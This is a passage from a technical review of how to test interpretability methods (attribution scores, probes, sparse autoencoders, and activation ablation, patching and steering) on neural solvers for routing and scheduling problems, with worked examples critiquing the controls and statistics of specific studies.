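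Fischer and colleagues judged both methods against two expectations that follow from the policy's reward. The policy should make products that are in demand and low in stock, and it should avoid switching products. They found that DeepSHAP matched these expectations more often and suited their data better. This is evidence that DeepSHAP's explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful, because the policy may not have learned what its designers expected. The expectations were also hard to contradict, because having just made a product should count in favour of making it again, but may count against it when another product is urgent.

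Part of the difference comes from the formulas. Eight on-off inputs record which product came last. If product 7 was not last, its input is 0, so its gradient times input score must also be 0. DeepSHAP compares the input with its average over a set of background examples, so the same 0 can count as evidence against making product 7. Fischer and colleagues report this pattern for DeepSHAP. They did not measure how often the two methods agreed.

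*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences between methods to two general sources, interactions between inputs and correlations between inputs. Its example contains the term 3 · X₁ · X₂, where X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, the term equals 3. A method that reveals only X₁ gives X₁ a score of 0, because the unknown X₂ averages out. A method that starts with all inputs known and removes X₁ gives it 3, and the Shapley value is 1.5. If the evaluator looks separately at cases with X₂ = 1 and cases with X₂ = −1, the three scores are the same.

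For a routing policy, the evaluator could likewise separate steps where the vehicle is nearly full from steps where it has plenty of room. If the methods agree within each group, their overall disagreement came from how capacity interacts with the other inputs.

Explanations can also concern different outputs. Beechey and Şimşek distinguish an input's influence on what a policy does, on the reward it then collects and on the reward it predicts. If two customers are equally good places to go next, a deadline may decide which one the policy visits without changing the cost of the route. That deadline should then score high for behaviour and zero for reward. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two differing attributions is correct before deciding which mathematical properties an attribution should have.

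### What the scores cannot tell

Some questions cannot be answered with any of a whole class of attribution methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

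The difficulty arises even with a single input. Let x be a customer's deadline, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and let F be the policy's margin.

| | F at 0 | F at 0.5 | F at 1 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +4 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

F is linear between these points and keeps its last slope beyond 1. Both policies get the same score, but a slightly later deadline raises the margin of the first and lowers that of the second. The gradient distinguishes the two policies where the score cannot, although it doesn't reliably show the effect of large changes.

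The theorem extends this to any number of inputs, provided that the class of possible networks is rich enough to include such piecewise linear functions and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. Under these conditions, no way of interpreting the scores can reliably distinguish two local behaviours better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

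They recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead, which amounts to the counterfactual edits of the previous section.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a limit for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated inputs, and shows that scores for whole groups can avoid it. Afifi's family scores don't automatically avoid it, because they are sums of scores computed for single inputs.

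Agreement between attribution methods needs to be interpreted as carefully as disagreement. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero always assign zero importance to a time window's opening time when it is 0, even if a later opening would send the vehicle elsewhere. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning to run further checks and notes that methods in close agreement may all be wrong. Agreement can also be produced deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) includes consensus between explanation methods in the training objective, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree.

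### Constraint-weighted attribution

Afifi's May study compares attributions with a reference answer instead of with one another. Its score Λₖ multiplies each constraint family's total of gradient times input by a weight λₖ, the average size of the family's dual values. The weights should correct for families that score high only because they contain many numbers. Suppose the totals for capacity, time windows and geometry are 2, 6 and 4, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Time windows have the highest unweighted total, but the weighted scores are 0.2, 1.2 and 2.0, so geometry ranks first.

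The certified edits are the smallest valid changes found that flip the policy's choice. For each edit, the reference answer is the family whose values changed most in total. Agreement is the share of edits for which the attribution's top family matches the reference answer.

| Problem | Certified flips | Unweighted | Weighted | Commonest reference family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 344 | 0.75 | 0.97 | Geometry |
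| Orienteering | 281 | 0.35 | 0.77 | Prizes |
| Flexible job-shop scheduling | 59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Machine eligibility |

Afifi concludes that the dual values correct the attribution when the family with the most numbers is not the one that limits the solution, and add nothing when it is.

### Would a constant answer do as well?

In scheduling, both versions of the attribution named machine eligibility at every step and matched the reference every time, so the reference must also have been machine eligibility for all 59 flips. Always answering "machine eligibility" without looking at the policy would also score 1.00. Afifi presents this result as a confirmed prediction, but it cannot show that either attribution is faithful, because the reference never varies.

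Afifi does not report how often the reference selected each family for the other two problems, and the meaning of the 0.97 agreement depends on those frequencies. Suppose geometry and time windows are the only families selected. If the reference selects geometry at 97% of flips and the weighted score always selects it, they agree at 97% of flips and κ is 0. If both select geometry at 80% of flips, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 97% agreement gives κ ≈ 0.91.

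One of Afifi's controls suggests that the reference varies little. In it, he computed weights with a different approximation of the dual values, and the resulting scores matched the reference at none of the 684 flips. Picking a family at random would have matched about a third of the time in the two routing problems and half the time in scheduling. One would expect no matches if the reference nearly always indicated one family and these scores nearly always indicated another.

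The reference also depends on how the search makes its edits. Each edit changes only one kind of feature, and the search keeps the edit that flips the decision with the smallest total change. But totals for coordinates, demands and times are not comparable, because they depend on the units and on how much noise the search adds to each feature. For example, recording positions in kilometres instead of metres would make changes to them look a thousand times smaller.

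Afifi reports that the most common family was the same under three measures of the size of a change, with and without an adjustment for the number of values in each family. If he applied these measures to edits that the search had already chosen, the result could not have been different, because an edit that changes only coordinates has all its change in geometry under any measure.

The reference also influenced the method. In orienteering, the top family at every step depends on whether the dual values within each family are averaged or summed. Afifi chose the average partly because it avoids favouring families with many constraints, and partly because it matches the reference's choice of prizes. The 0.77 for orienteering therefore doesn't come from an independent test, and the test would be worth repeating on new instances with the method fixed in advance.

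### Are the 344 flips independent?

For vehicle routing, the weighted score alone matched the reference at 81 flips, and the unweighted score alone at 7. Afifi uses McNemar's test to check whether a split this uneven could arise by chance, and obtains a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The test assumes that the 344 flips are independent, but they come from only three networks with 16 instances each. The dual values are the same at every step of an instance, so if the weights favour the right family at one step, they will probably favour it at the next.

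The 344 flips come from 48 combinations of network and instance, or about 7.2 flips per combination. If results within a combination have a correlation of 0.5, the correction used earlier divides 344 by 1 + (7.2 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 84 independent flips. With a correlation of 1, it leaves 48. If all three networks solved the same 16 instances, the effective number is even lower.

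Even so, the difference between the two scores is probably real. For vehicle routing, agreement varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between the three networks, far less than the difference of 0.22 between the scores. But more independent data would not show whether the weighted score beats a constant answer.

### Do the dual values describe the policy?

The dual values depend only on the instance, so any two policies receive the same weights for it. The formula multiplies these weights by the gradient, which does depend on the policy, so a policy that ignores deadlines gets a score of zero for them whatever their weight. However, the weights can reverse the ranking of families that the policy does use. In the example above, the policy responds most to time windows, but the weighted scores ranked geometry first.

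The weights may be justified, because a well-trained policy has probably learned something about which constraints are tight. To test this, the evaluator could give each instance the dual values of another instance chosen at random. If agreement with the reference stays at 0.97, the weights carry no information about the individual instance and only favour one family throughout. A second check would use policies that solve the same instances by different rules. The reference should then differ between policies, and a faithful attribution should change with it.

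### Policies with a planted rule

The most reliable way to check an attribution method is to test it on a policy whose rule the evaluator chose. Researchers have built similar tests for other kinds of network. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers trained so that their internal steps follow a known algorithm. MIB (2025) is a benchmark that scores how well methods locate the components or variables behind a behaviour, mostly in ordinary language models.

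In 2021, Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer warned that a graph network may solve a task without using the evidence planted in its training data. For example, it may need only part of a pattern, or treat one answer as the default. An accurate explanation then looks wrong because it doesn't match the planted evidence.

None of the four main studies of learned solvers tests attributions on a policy with a planted rule, and Afifi writes in his July study that the field still lacks a standard benchmark for explanations. The program for near but isolated cities, from the surrogate that Duan and colleagues built for POMO, could serve as a simple start. Used alone as a policy on 100 cities, it has a known answer because a candidate's score depends only on the positions of the current city, the candidate and the candidate's nearest unvisited neighbour. With that score as F, small movements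 of the other 97 cities have no effect, so a gradient that gave them any weight would be wrong.

A formula this short is easier to explain than a neural network, so the evaluator also needs a planted rule in the architecture under study:

1. Choose a rule, such as "go to the feasible customer with the earliest deadline".
2. Generate instances in which deadlines are unrelated to positions and demands, so that the network cannot substitute one for another.
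3. Train a network of the same design as the real policy to imitate the rule.
4. Test it on steps where other rules would choose differently, and check that changing positions or demands under a frozen mask leaves its choices alone.
5. Compute the attributions, and measure how much of the total score falls on the deadlines that matter.

The right answer still depends on F. If each customer's logit is the negative of its deadline, only P's deadline matters when F is the logit of P, but both P's and Q's deadlines matter when F is the margin of P over Q.

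A rule that changes at a threshold makes a harder test. Suppose a policy goes to the nearest customer while more than half of its capacity remains, and to the customer with the earliest deadline after that. With 60% remaining, the gradient with respect to capacity is zero. This is correct for small changes, but a drop to 45% may change the choice. An evaluator who builds such a rule into a policy has to decide in advance whether the correct answer includes capacity.

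Failing a planted test is stronger evidence about an attribution method than passing one. A method that gives high scores to demands in a network known to ignore them is unlikely to do better on a real solver. But a method that passes may still fail on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which may combine distance, capacity and deadlines in ways that a one-line rule cannot.

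## Testing what a probe shows

The tests so far change a policy's input. Probes read its activations instead, and a high probe score is supposed to show that the network has worked out some property, such as the distance between two points. But the property may be easy to compute from the raw input, or the probe itself may have done the computing. An evaluator can check for both:

1. Choose a property and fix how to label it.
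2. Record activations on many instances, and keep all examples from one instance on the same side of the split between training and test data.
3. Train the probe and score it on the test data.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained copy of the network.
5. Train it on arbitrary labels, to see how much it can memorise.
6. Score simple rules, such as "the nearest point", on the same examples.

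The evidence about the network is the difference between the probe's score and the best of these controls.

### Distance and the raw input

For the distance task, Zhang and colleagues paired the current point with one random candidate in each of 10,000 instances. The table gives their probes' scores on 20 points for this task and for telling optimal edges from greedy ones, with and without the element-by-element products of the two embeddings:

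| Embeddings | Distance (R²) | Distance, with products | Optimal or greedy edge (AUC) | Optimal or greedy edge, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before attention | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The embeddings before attention are a linear map of the coordinates, so they serve as the raw-input control. Without product terms, their R² for distance is zero. A point near the left edge of the square is, on average, as far from the others as a point near the right edge, so no weighted sum of coordinates can predict distance.

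Adding products raises the score to 0.71 without any help from the network. For points spread evenly over a unit square, the squared distance

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²

has a variance of 14/180. A probe with the coordinates and the products x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ lacks only the four squares, such as x₁². A straight line fits x² well between 0 and 1 and leaves a variance of just 1/180 for each square. The probe can therefore reach

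R² = 1 − 4/14 = 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

This calculation is for the squared distance, but the measured score for the distance itself is almost the same.

With products, the baseline is therefore 0.71 rather than zero. AM's last layer scores 0.22 above that, and POMO's only 0.08 above. On 100 points, POMO's improvement is 0.18. POMO's score on 20 points is 0.95 after its first attention layer and falls to 0.79 by the sixth. The later layers may have lost some of the information or store it in a form this probe cannot read.

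A probe on LEHD needs no products, probably because LEHD's decoder layers combine each candidate's vector with the current point's vector. When Zhang and colleagues probed the distance between two unvisited points instead, R² fell to 0.09. LEHD's last layer therefore makes distances from the current point easy to read, but not distances in general.

The raw-input score has to be measured separately for each network. DIFUSCO is a solver that forms a tour by gradually removing noise from a random one. Its embeddings already give an R² of 0.95 for distance before the first graph layer, and 0.87 after the twelfth.

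Some properties are already in the input. A probe can recover the sum of two customers' demands with an R² of 1 before any attention layer, so a high score in a later layer shows only that the network has kept the information. For POMO on 100 customers, the score after the last layer is 0.87 when the probe uses the two embeddings and 0.13 when it uses only their products. Zhang and colleagues see such low product scores as support for their concern that policies rely on the mask, but the 0.87 shows that most of the information is still there. Whether a customer fits also depends on the vehicle's remaining capacity, which this probe did not test.

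### A label that nearness gives away

Zhang and colleagues take the results on optimal and greedy edges as evidence that the networks have learned to avoid short-sighted choices. The raw embeddings stay near chance, while the trained layers reach 0.76 to 0.86. As a further control, they trained a classifier on distance alone. Its AUC was 0.64, which they describe as close to chance.

That control understates how well distance separates optimal edges from greedy ones. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and the two can come from different instances. Suppose the greedy and optimal edges have lengths of 0.10 and 0.14 in one instance, and 0.20 and 0.25 in another. The optimal edge is longer in both instances, so comparing lengths within each instance identifies it every time. But the optimal edge in the first instance is shorter than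 the greedy edge in the second, so length ranks the optimal edge higher in only three of the four comparisons, and the AUC is 0.75.

If the edges are compared where the optimal and greedy tours first diverge, the optimal edge is always the longer one, because the greedy rule picks the nearest available point. The label then only indicates whether a candidate is *not* the nearest available point. A probe could therefore score perfectly on a network that only marks the nearest point, as a purely greedy policy does.

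The probe results still show that the trained layers relate a candidate to its surroundings, whereas the raw embeddings do not. To test for foresight, the evaluator could replace the greedy edges with edges of the same length as the optimal ones, leading to points that are neither optimal nor nearest.

### Random labels and untrained networks

A flexible probe can memorise its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this in language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer were about as accurate as linear ones on the real task but much less selective.

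Customers do not recur from one instance to the next as words do, so a control task for routing has to use their positions. One option is to divide the square into 16 cells and give each of the 256 ordered pairs of cells a random number. With 10,000 examples, each pair of cells comes up about 39 times, often enough to memorise. If a linear probe has an R² of 0.93 for distance and 0.05 for the random numbers, its selectivity is 0.88. If a larger probe has 0.97 and 0.70, its selectivity is 0.27, so its 0.97 for distance is weaker evidence than the linear probe's 0.93.

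Zhang and colleagues ran a different check with random labels, on a solver for problems in which the distance from i to j can differ from the distance from j to i. They replaced each label with an unrelated distance and obtained an R² of −0.02. This is reassuring about the split between training and test data, but it does not measure memorisation, because the random labels follow no pattern that recurs in the test data. Even a probe that had memorised every training example would fail.

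They also swapped the two directions, so the probe had to predict the distance from j to i from embeddings meant for the trip from i to j. R² fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. Part of the remaining 0.25 may reflect the similarity between the two distances.

Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the probe's score comes from the architecture. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on randomly initialised language networks can do strikingly well, but the effect disappeared when they gave the probes less training data. The same could happen in routing, because an attention layer with random weights still mixes the coordinates of different points nonlinearly, and a linear probe can combine the results into an estimate of distance.

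The last layer's embeddings differ from those before attention because of both the architecture and the learned weights, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues report that LEHD reaches its best score on optimal and greedy edges at the start of training, and conclude that it learns early to avoid short-sighted choices. Alternatively, the architecture might provide this information without much learning. Probing LEHD before its first training update would help distinguish between these explanations.

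The same control matters for their job-shop result. A linear probe separates correctly ordered pairs of operations from incorrectly ordered ones with an AUC of 1. But the order of operations is part of the solver's input, so a probe on an untrained network might score just as well.

### Probes for later moves

The probes that Askari and colleagues trained on a policy's own later choices need similar controls. For layer 5 of LEHD's decoder on 100 points, these probes picked the right point this often:

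| Steps ahead | All steps | Steps where LEHD's next move is not to the nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 15.2% |

With 50 points left, a random guess would be right 2% of the time. For AM and POMO, accuracy drops sharply after the first step. The comparison with LEHD is not exact, because the probes for AM and POMO used products of decoder and encoder vectors, while those for LEHD used its decoder vectors directly. AM and POMO could hold information about later moves in some other form.

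The filter behind the right-hand column checks only the next move, so a simple rule could still predict the point two steps ahead. Suppose point A is 0.10 to the right of the current point, B is 0.12 to the left, and C is 0.05 beyond B. LEHD goes to B, then C. The step passes the filter because A was nearer than B, but "the nearest point to the next one" correctly predicts C.

Duan and colleagues found that the rule of going to the nearest unvisited city matches about 83% of the decisions in good tours. If this also holds for LEHD's second moves after the filter, anyone who knew LEHD's next move could use the rule to predict the one after it more accurately than the probe, which scored 68.4%.

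The probe could not apply such a rule by itself, because it scores each candidate from that candidate's vector alone. LEHD must therefore already have combined information about the candidate with information about its own next move. It remains uncertain whether this information is a plan or just a greedy continuation of that move.

The probe might also be relying on the policy's second choice. LEHD may well visit a point soon after nearly choosing it, and the logits are a linear function of the last layer, so a probe could easily recover the second choice from that layer. An evaluator could measure how often three simple rules predict the point two steps ahead: the nearest point to the next one, the policy's current second choice, and the nearest point it has just passed over. The probe's accuracy on the steps where all three rules fail would be much stronger evidence of planning.

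### Information spread over several directions

Some methods look for a single direction in the activations that corresponds to a property. In his July study, Afifi splits each encoder's embeddings into components. One method he uses finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and another looks for statistically independent directions. He then measures how well a constraint family correlates with its best single component and with the best combination of k components.

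The encoder with a mixture of experts does worse than the plain graph encoder on single components for several constraint families. With combinations of components, it comes within about 0.04 of the plain encoder. Afifi concludes that the mixture-of-experts encoder holds about as much information but spreads it over several components, which he calls distributed coding.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose four components are independent, each has a variance of 1, and the property is

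y = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 2.

The variance of y is also 1, and y has a correlation of 0.5 with each component. Each component alone explains 25% of the variance, but together they explain all of it. If the axes were rotated so that one pointed along y, that axis would have a correlation of 1 with y, although the embeddings would contain the same information.

Combinations of components need their own control, because adding components raises the score even for an unrelated property. If the same 128 instances, the number in Afifi's experiments, were used for both fitting and scoring, ten components would explain about 10/127 ≈ 8% of the variance in pure noise, a correlation of 0.28. The real score should be compared with the score from repeating the fit on shuffled labels.

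Afifi gives the attention encoder an F1 score of about 0.5 for whether routes are open, and the graph encoders about 1. Yet he also reports that the attention encoder's main component has a correlation of −1.00 with this property, which would let a linear probe read it without error. Judging by the caption of his table, the F1 scores may come from clustering the embeddings. If so, a low score does not mean that the information is missing. The input also includes whether routes are open, so a perfect score is not evidence of learning.

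Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in LEHD, where most of the probe's weight is on a few dimensions. Dimension 31 of the candidate's embedding had the largest coefficient both for distance and for optimal and greedy edges. It still did when they applied a network trained on 20 points to instances with 100. In AM and POMO, the dimensions with the largest coefficients mostly changed.

With 256 coefficients, about 13 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this, and LEHD's main dimensions remained significant. The size of a coefficient can still be misleading, because it depends on the scale of the activations, and some of LEHD's activations reach the tens. A coefficient of 0.5 on a dimension that typically varies by 20 moves the prediction by 10, while a coefficient of 4 on one that varies by 1 moves it by only 4. Multiplying each coefficient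 by the standard deviation of its dimension makes them comparable.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only properties that someone has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the activations without using labels. The autoencoder is a small network that expands an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, called features, sets all but the largest few to zero, and reconstructs the original vector from those that remain. Because only a few features are active at once, researchers hope that each one will stand for a single recognisable concept.

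Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, applied this method to an attention-based solver whose tours on 100 points were about 99% optimal. They trained the autoencoder on the final encoder activations from 100,000 instances. The autoencoder had four times as many features as the embedding had dimensions, and a tenth of them could be active for any one point. An embedding with 128 dimensions would give 512 features, with about 51 active.

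To interpret a feature, they plotted ten instances on top of one another and coloured each point by how active the feature was. Some features were active on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band around all the points would form. Others were active on dense clusters or divided the points along a line or curve.

These names come from looking at plots and still need to be checked by measurement. In an evenly filled square, points on the hull lie near the edges, so a feature that only tracked distance from the centre would look much like a hull detector. The evaluator could test the feature on points that are close to an edge but inside the hull. The choice of autoencoder may also have favoured features that look meaningful, because Narad and colleagues compared 24 settings and chose one partly by judging how interpretable its features were.

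An untrained solver would be a useful control here too. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can produce features with similar interpretability scores from trained and randomly initialised language models. Narad and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational and leave testing whether any feature affects which point the solver chooses to later work.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the route

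Probes can also be useful without explaining the policy. In *Beyond Solving*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) trained probes to answer planners' questions, such as which stop to drop to save the most time, or which leg of a route would be worst to lose. The probes' inputs were the frozen activations of a solver for real road networks, and the data came from 80 cities.

A stop's label is the percentage by which the route shortens when the stop is removed and a conventional heuristic solver solves the problem again. If the original route takes 200 minutes and the new one takes 188, the label is 6%. A leg's label is how much longer the new route is when the vehicle is forbidden from making that trip.

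Their controls are stronger than those of most probing studies. One is a local repair, which takes little compute and skips a stop while keeping the others in order. If the trips to and from the stop take 6 and 7 minutes, and the direct trip between its neighbours takes 5, skipping it saves 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 minutes, or 4%. The repair misses the other 4 minutes that the solver saves by reordering the remaining stops. For the other control, they trained the same kinds of probe on coordinates, travel costs and summary figures instead of activations.

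Probes given the activations did best on most tasks, and beat local repair at predicting the effect of forbidding a leg. So the activations provide information that the same probes could not easily extract from the raw data. Scores also varied between training checkpoints, which suggests that training affects how useful the activations are.

The labels, however, describe how a conventional solver responds to the change, not how the learned policy would. Accurate prediction shows that the activations contain information about the instance that is useful to a planner. The experiment does not test whether the policy uses the effect of dropping a stop when it chooses the next stop.

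### Presence without use

Zhang and colleagues' probe for whether two customers share a route shows that a probe can score well even when the policy makes poor decisions. With products, the raw embeddings give an AUC of 0.58 on 100 customers, so the trained layers clearly add something. Askari and colleagues measured the optimality gaps on evenly scattered customers.

| Policy | AUC for shared routes | Optimality gap |
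|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.93 | 7.67% |
| LEHD | 0.86 | 4.18% |
| POMO | 0.80 | 2.98% |

The policy with the highest probe score produces the worst routes, and the one with the lowest score produces the best. AM's decoder may make little use of the information in its encoder. The probe may also be detecting something simpler, such as whether two customers lie in the same direction from the depot. Testing for that would need a separate control.

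Even with every control in place, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information in a form the probe can decode. A linear probe can also fail when the policy does have the information, because AM and POMO multiply vectors in their decoders and can use relations that a weighted sum misses. To test whether the policy uses the information a probe finds, the evaluator has to change the activations, for instance by zeroing the dimensions the probe identifies or steering along the probe's direction.

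## Intervening on the network's activations

An evaluator can test whether a policy uses the information a probe decodes by changing the activations while the network runs on the same instance, then checking whether the policy's choice changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Let h be one activation vector at one step, such as customer 12's vector after the fourth decoder layer.

Ablation erases the information in h by replacing h with something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists the usual substitutes: zeros, the average over many samples, random noise, or the activation from a different run. The choice of substitute can change the result. Suppose h is a single number, 0.8 at this step and 0.6 on average, and the margin of P over Q is 3h − 1.5, which is 0.9 at this step. Setting h to zero makes the margin −1.5, so the policy switches to Q. Setting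 it to the average makes the margin 0.3, so the policy stays with P. This network may never produce h = 0, so zero is not necessarily a neutral substitute.

Replacing a vector with its average can also understate its importance. Askari and colleagues compared the current point's vectors across instances in LEHD and found an average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.19 before the decoder and 0.89 after its fourth layer. Replacing the vector with its average at that layer would change it little, so a small effect there would not show that the current point is unimportant.

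Patching replaces h with its value from another run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), also a review, writes it as an algorithm, which for a routing policy looks like this:

1. Run the policy on a source instance and store h.
2. Run it on the target instance up to the same place in the network.
3. Replace the target's h with the stored one.
4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the choice and the margin with those of an ordinary run on the target.

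The terms overlap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give "resample ablation" as another name for patching. A patch can replace a component's output everywhere or only on its way to one later component, a distinction made in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

Steering keeps h and adds a push of strength α along a chosen direction v:

h̃ = h + α · v.

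### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a choice if the choice changes when the evaluator removes it. It is sufficient if the choice survives when only that component remains, or if patching it alone carries the choice over to another run. The two properties come apart when components work together:

| How two components combine | Remove one of them | Keep only one of them |
|---|---|---|
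| Either is enough | Choice survives | Choice survives |
| Both must be present | Choice changes | Choice changes |

An evaluator who only removes components one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither of two components matters when either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Only keeping components one at a time leads to the same mistake when the behaviour needs both.

### Two dimensions of LEHD's last layer

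Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on LEHD. They had used probes to identify dimensions 31 and 97 of each candidate's 128-dimensional last-layer vector.

| Change to the last-layer vectors | Optimality gap, 100 points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Keep only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Keep only 7 and 78 | 384.19% |
| Zero 31 | 0.90% |
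| Zero 97 | 1.80% |
| Zero 31 and 97 | 60.43% |
| Zero 98 and 126 | 0.62% |

So dimensions 31 and 97 together are nearly sufficient for good tours, and good tours need at least one of them. The result also holds on larger instances. With only these two dimensions, the gap on 1,000 points is 3.56%, compared with 3.17% for the full vectors.

The single ablations would have hidden this. Zeroing dimension 31 adds 0.33 points to the gap and zeroing 97 adds 1.23, or 1.56 in total, while zeroing both adds almost 60. This is what redundancy looks like. Suppose the logits of two candidates are sums of these contributions:

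| Candidate | From 31 | From 97 | From the rest | Logit | Without 31 | Without 97 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

P keeps the highest score until both dimensions are ablated. Testing every pair of 128 dimensions would take 8,128 ablations, so it makes sense to start with pairs whose contributions rise and fall together.

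In earlier layers, backup components can cause a similar pattern. When researchers remove one part of a language model, later parts sometimes change their output and make up for the loss. This self-repair cannot explain the figures for LEHD, because only the linear map that produces the logits follows the last layer.

The 0.75% gap for dimensions 32 and 97 is surprising because the probes did not single out 32. The most likely explanation is that 97 is nearly sufficient alone and 32 contributes little. Zeroing 31 while leaving 97 in place gives a gap of only 0.90%, but zeroing both makes tour quality collapse, even though 32 remains. If 32 duplicated the function of 31, it should have prevented the collapse, unless the other 125 dimensions masked its effect. Keeping 97 alone, and then with several randomly chosen partners, would test this explanation. The failed pairs in the table do not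 test it because they contain neither 31 nor 97.

### What a test at the last layer can reach

In LEHD, as Luo and colleagues define it, the logit of candidate i is a linear map of that candidate's own last-layer vector:

uᵢ = Σ_d w_d · h_{i,d}.

The contribution of dimension d is therefore w_d · h_{i,d}, which the evaluator can calculate without an ablation. Only differences between candidates affect the probabilities, because the softmax cancels anything that raises all logits equally. Dimension 98, which Zhang and colleagues chose for its large activations, may have so little effect because its contributions are nearly the same for every candidate or because its weight is small.

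The formula also guarantees that the single direction w is sufficient. If the evaluator keeps only the part of each vector that lies along w, every logit stays the same, whatever the network has learned. Zhang and colleagues found that two of LEHD's axes, dimensions 31 and 97, can nearly replace w. This shows where LEHD stores its final score, but not how its six decoder layers computed it. A network that looked ahead and one that only compared distances could both store their scores in those dimensions.

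In the same formula, the current point's last-layer vector does not enter any candidate's logit, so an evaluator could replace it with random numbers without changing the choice. This undermines one interpretation of dimensions 31 and 97. Zhang and colleagues plot an instance's points by their values on these dimensions and observe that the current point lies closer to the optimal next point than to the nearest one on the map. They take this as a view of how the model decides, but the model cannot be selecting the next point by its closeness to the current point in this plot.

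LEHD's design offers a way to look further back. Each decoder layer adds the output of an attention step and of a small feed-forward network to the vector it receives, and Luo and colleagues left out the normalisation that usually follows. The last-layer vector is therefore a plain sum:

hᵢ⁽⁶⁾ = hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ + Σₗ (attentionₗ,ᵢ + feed-forwardₗ,ᵢ), for layers l = 1 to 6.

Multiplying each term by w splits every logit into 13 parts. If the third layer's attention supplies most of the difference between P and Q, the evaluator can ablate or patch that attention. The split measures only what each part adds directly to the logit, whereas ablating a part also shows its effect through later layers.

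### Steering the later points of another route

Askari and colleagues intervened before the last layer, to test whether LEHD uses the information about later moves that their probes had found. As in their experiment with moved coordinates, a is the policy's choice, b₁ its second choice, and b₂ to b₅ the points it would visit after b₁. This time they left the coordinates alone and pushed the activation vector r of each point from b₂ to b₅ along the direction W of the probe that predicts a visit that many steps ahead:

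r̃ = r + α · W / ‖W‖².

The probe's score is W · r + b, so dividing by the squared length of W means the push raises the score by exactly α. With α = 5, the probe's odds for that point relative to any unchanged point rise by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148.

They did not touch the vectors of a and b₁. The outcome was again the change in the logit of b₁ minus the logit of a. Two controls used the same number of pushes:

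- random directions, with pushes of the same length;
- the probe directions, but applied to points at other, randomly chosen positions later in the route.

With 100 points, the push shifted LEHD's preference towards b₁, while the controls left its decision unchanged. In vehicle routing with 100 customers, the push again produced a larger shift than either control.

Each logit depends only on its candidate's own last-layer vector, so pushing b₂'s vector in the last layer cannot change the logit of a or b₁. The effect must come from a push in an earlier layer, with a later attention step passing the change on to the vectors of a and b₁. This effect is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that information in the vectors of later points reaches the current decision.

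It is less certain whether that information is a plan. A random direction in 128 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 1/√128 ≈ 0.09 with any given direction, so random pushes mostly miss the directions the network uses. They rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect, but another meaningful direction, such as one for closeness, might work as well. Points much later in the route also tend to be farther from b₁ on the map, so distance could explain why pushing them had no effect. A closer control would push points that are as near to b₁ as b₂ to b₅ are but do not lie on its route. It would also help to test whether pushing the points that follow a strengthens the preference for a, as it should if the information is a plan.

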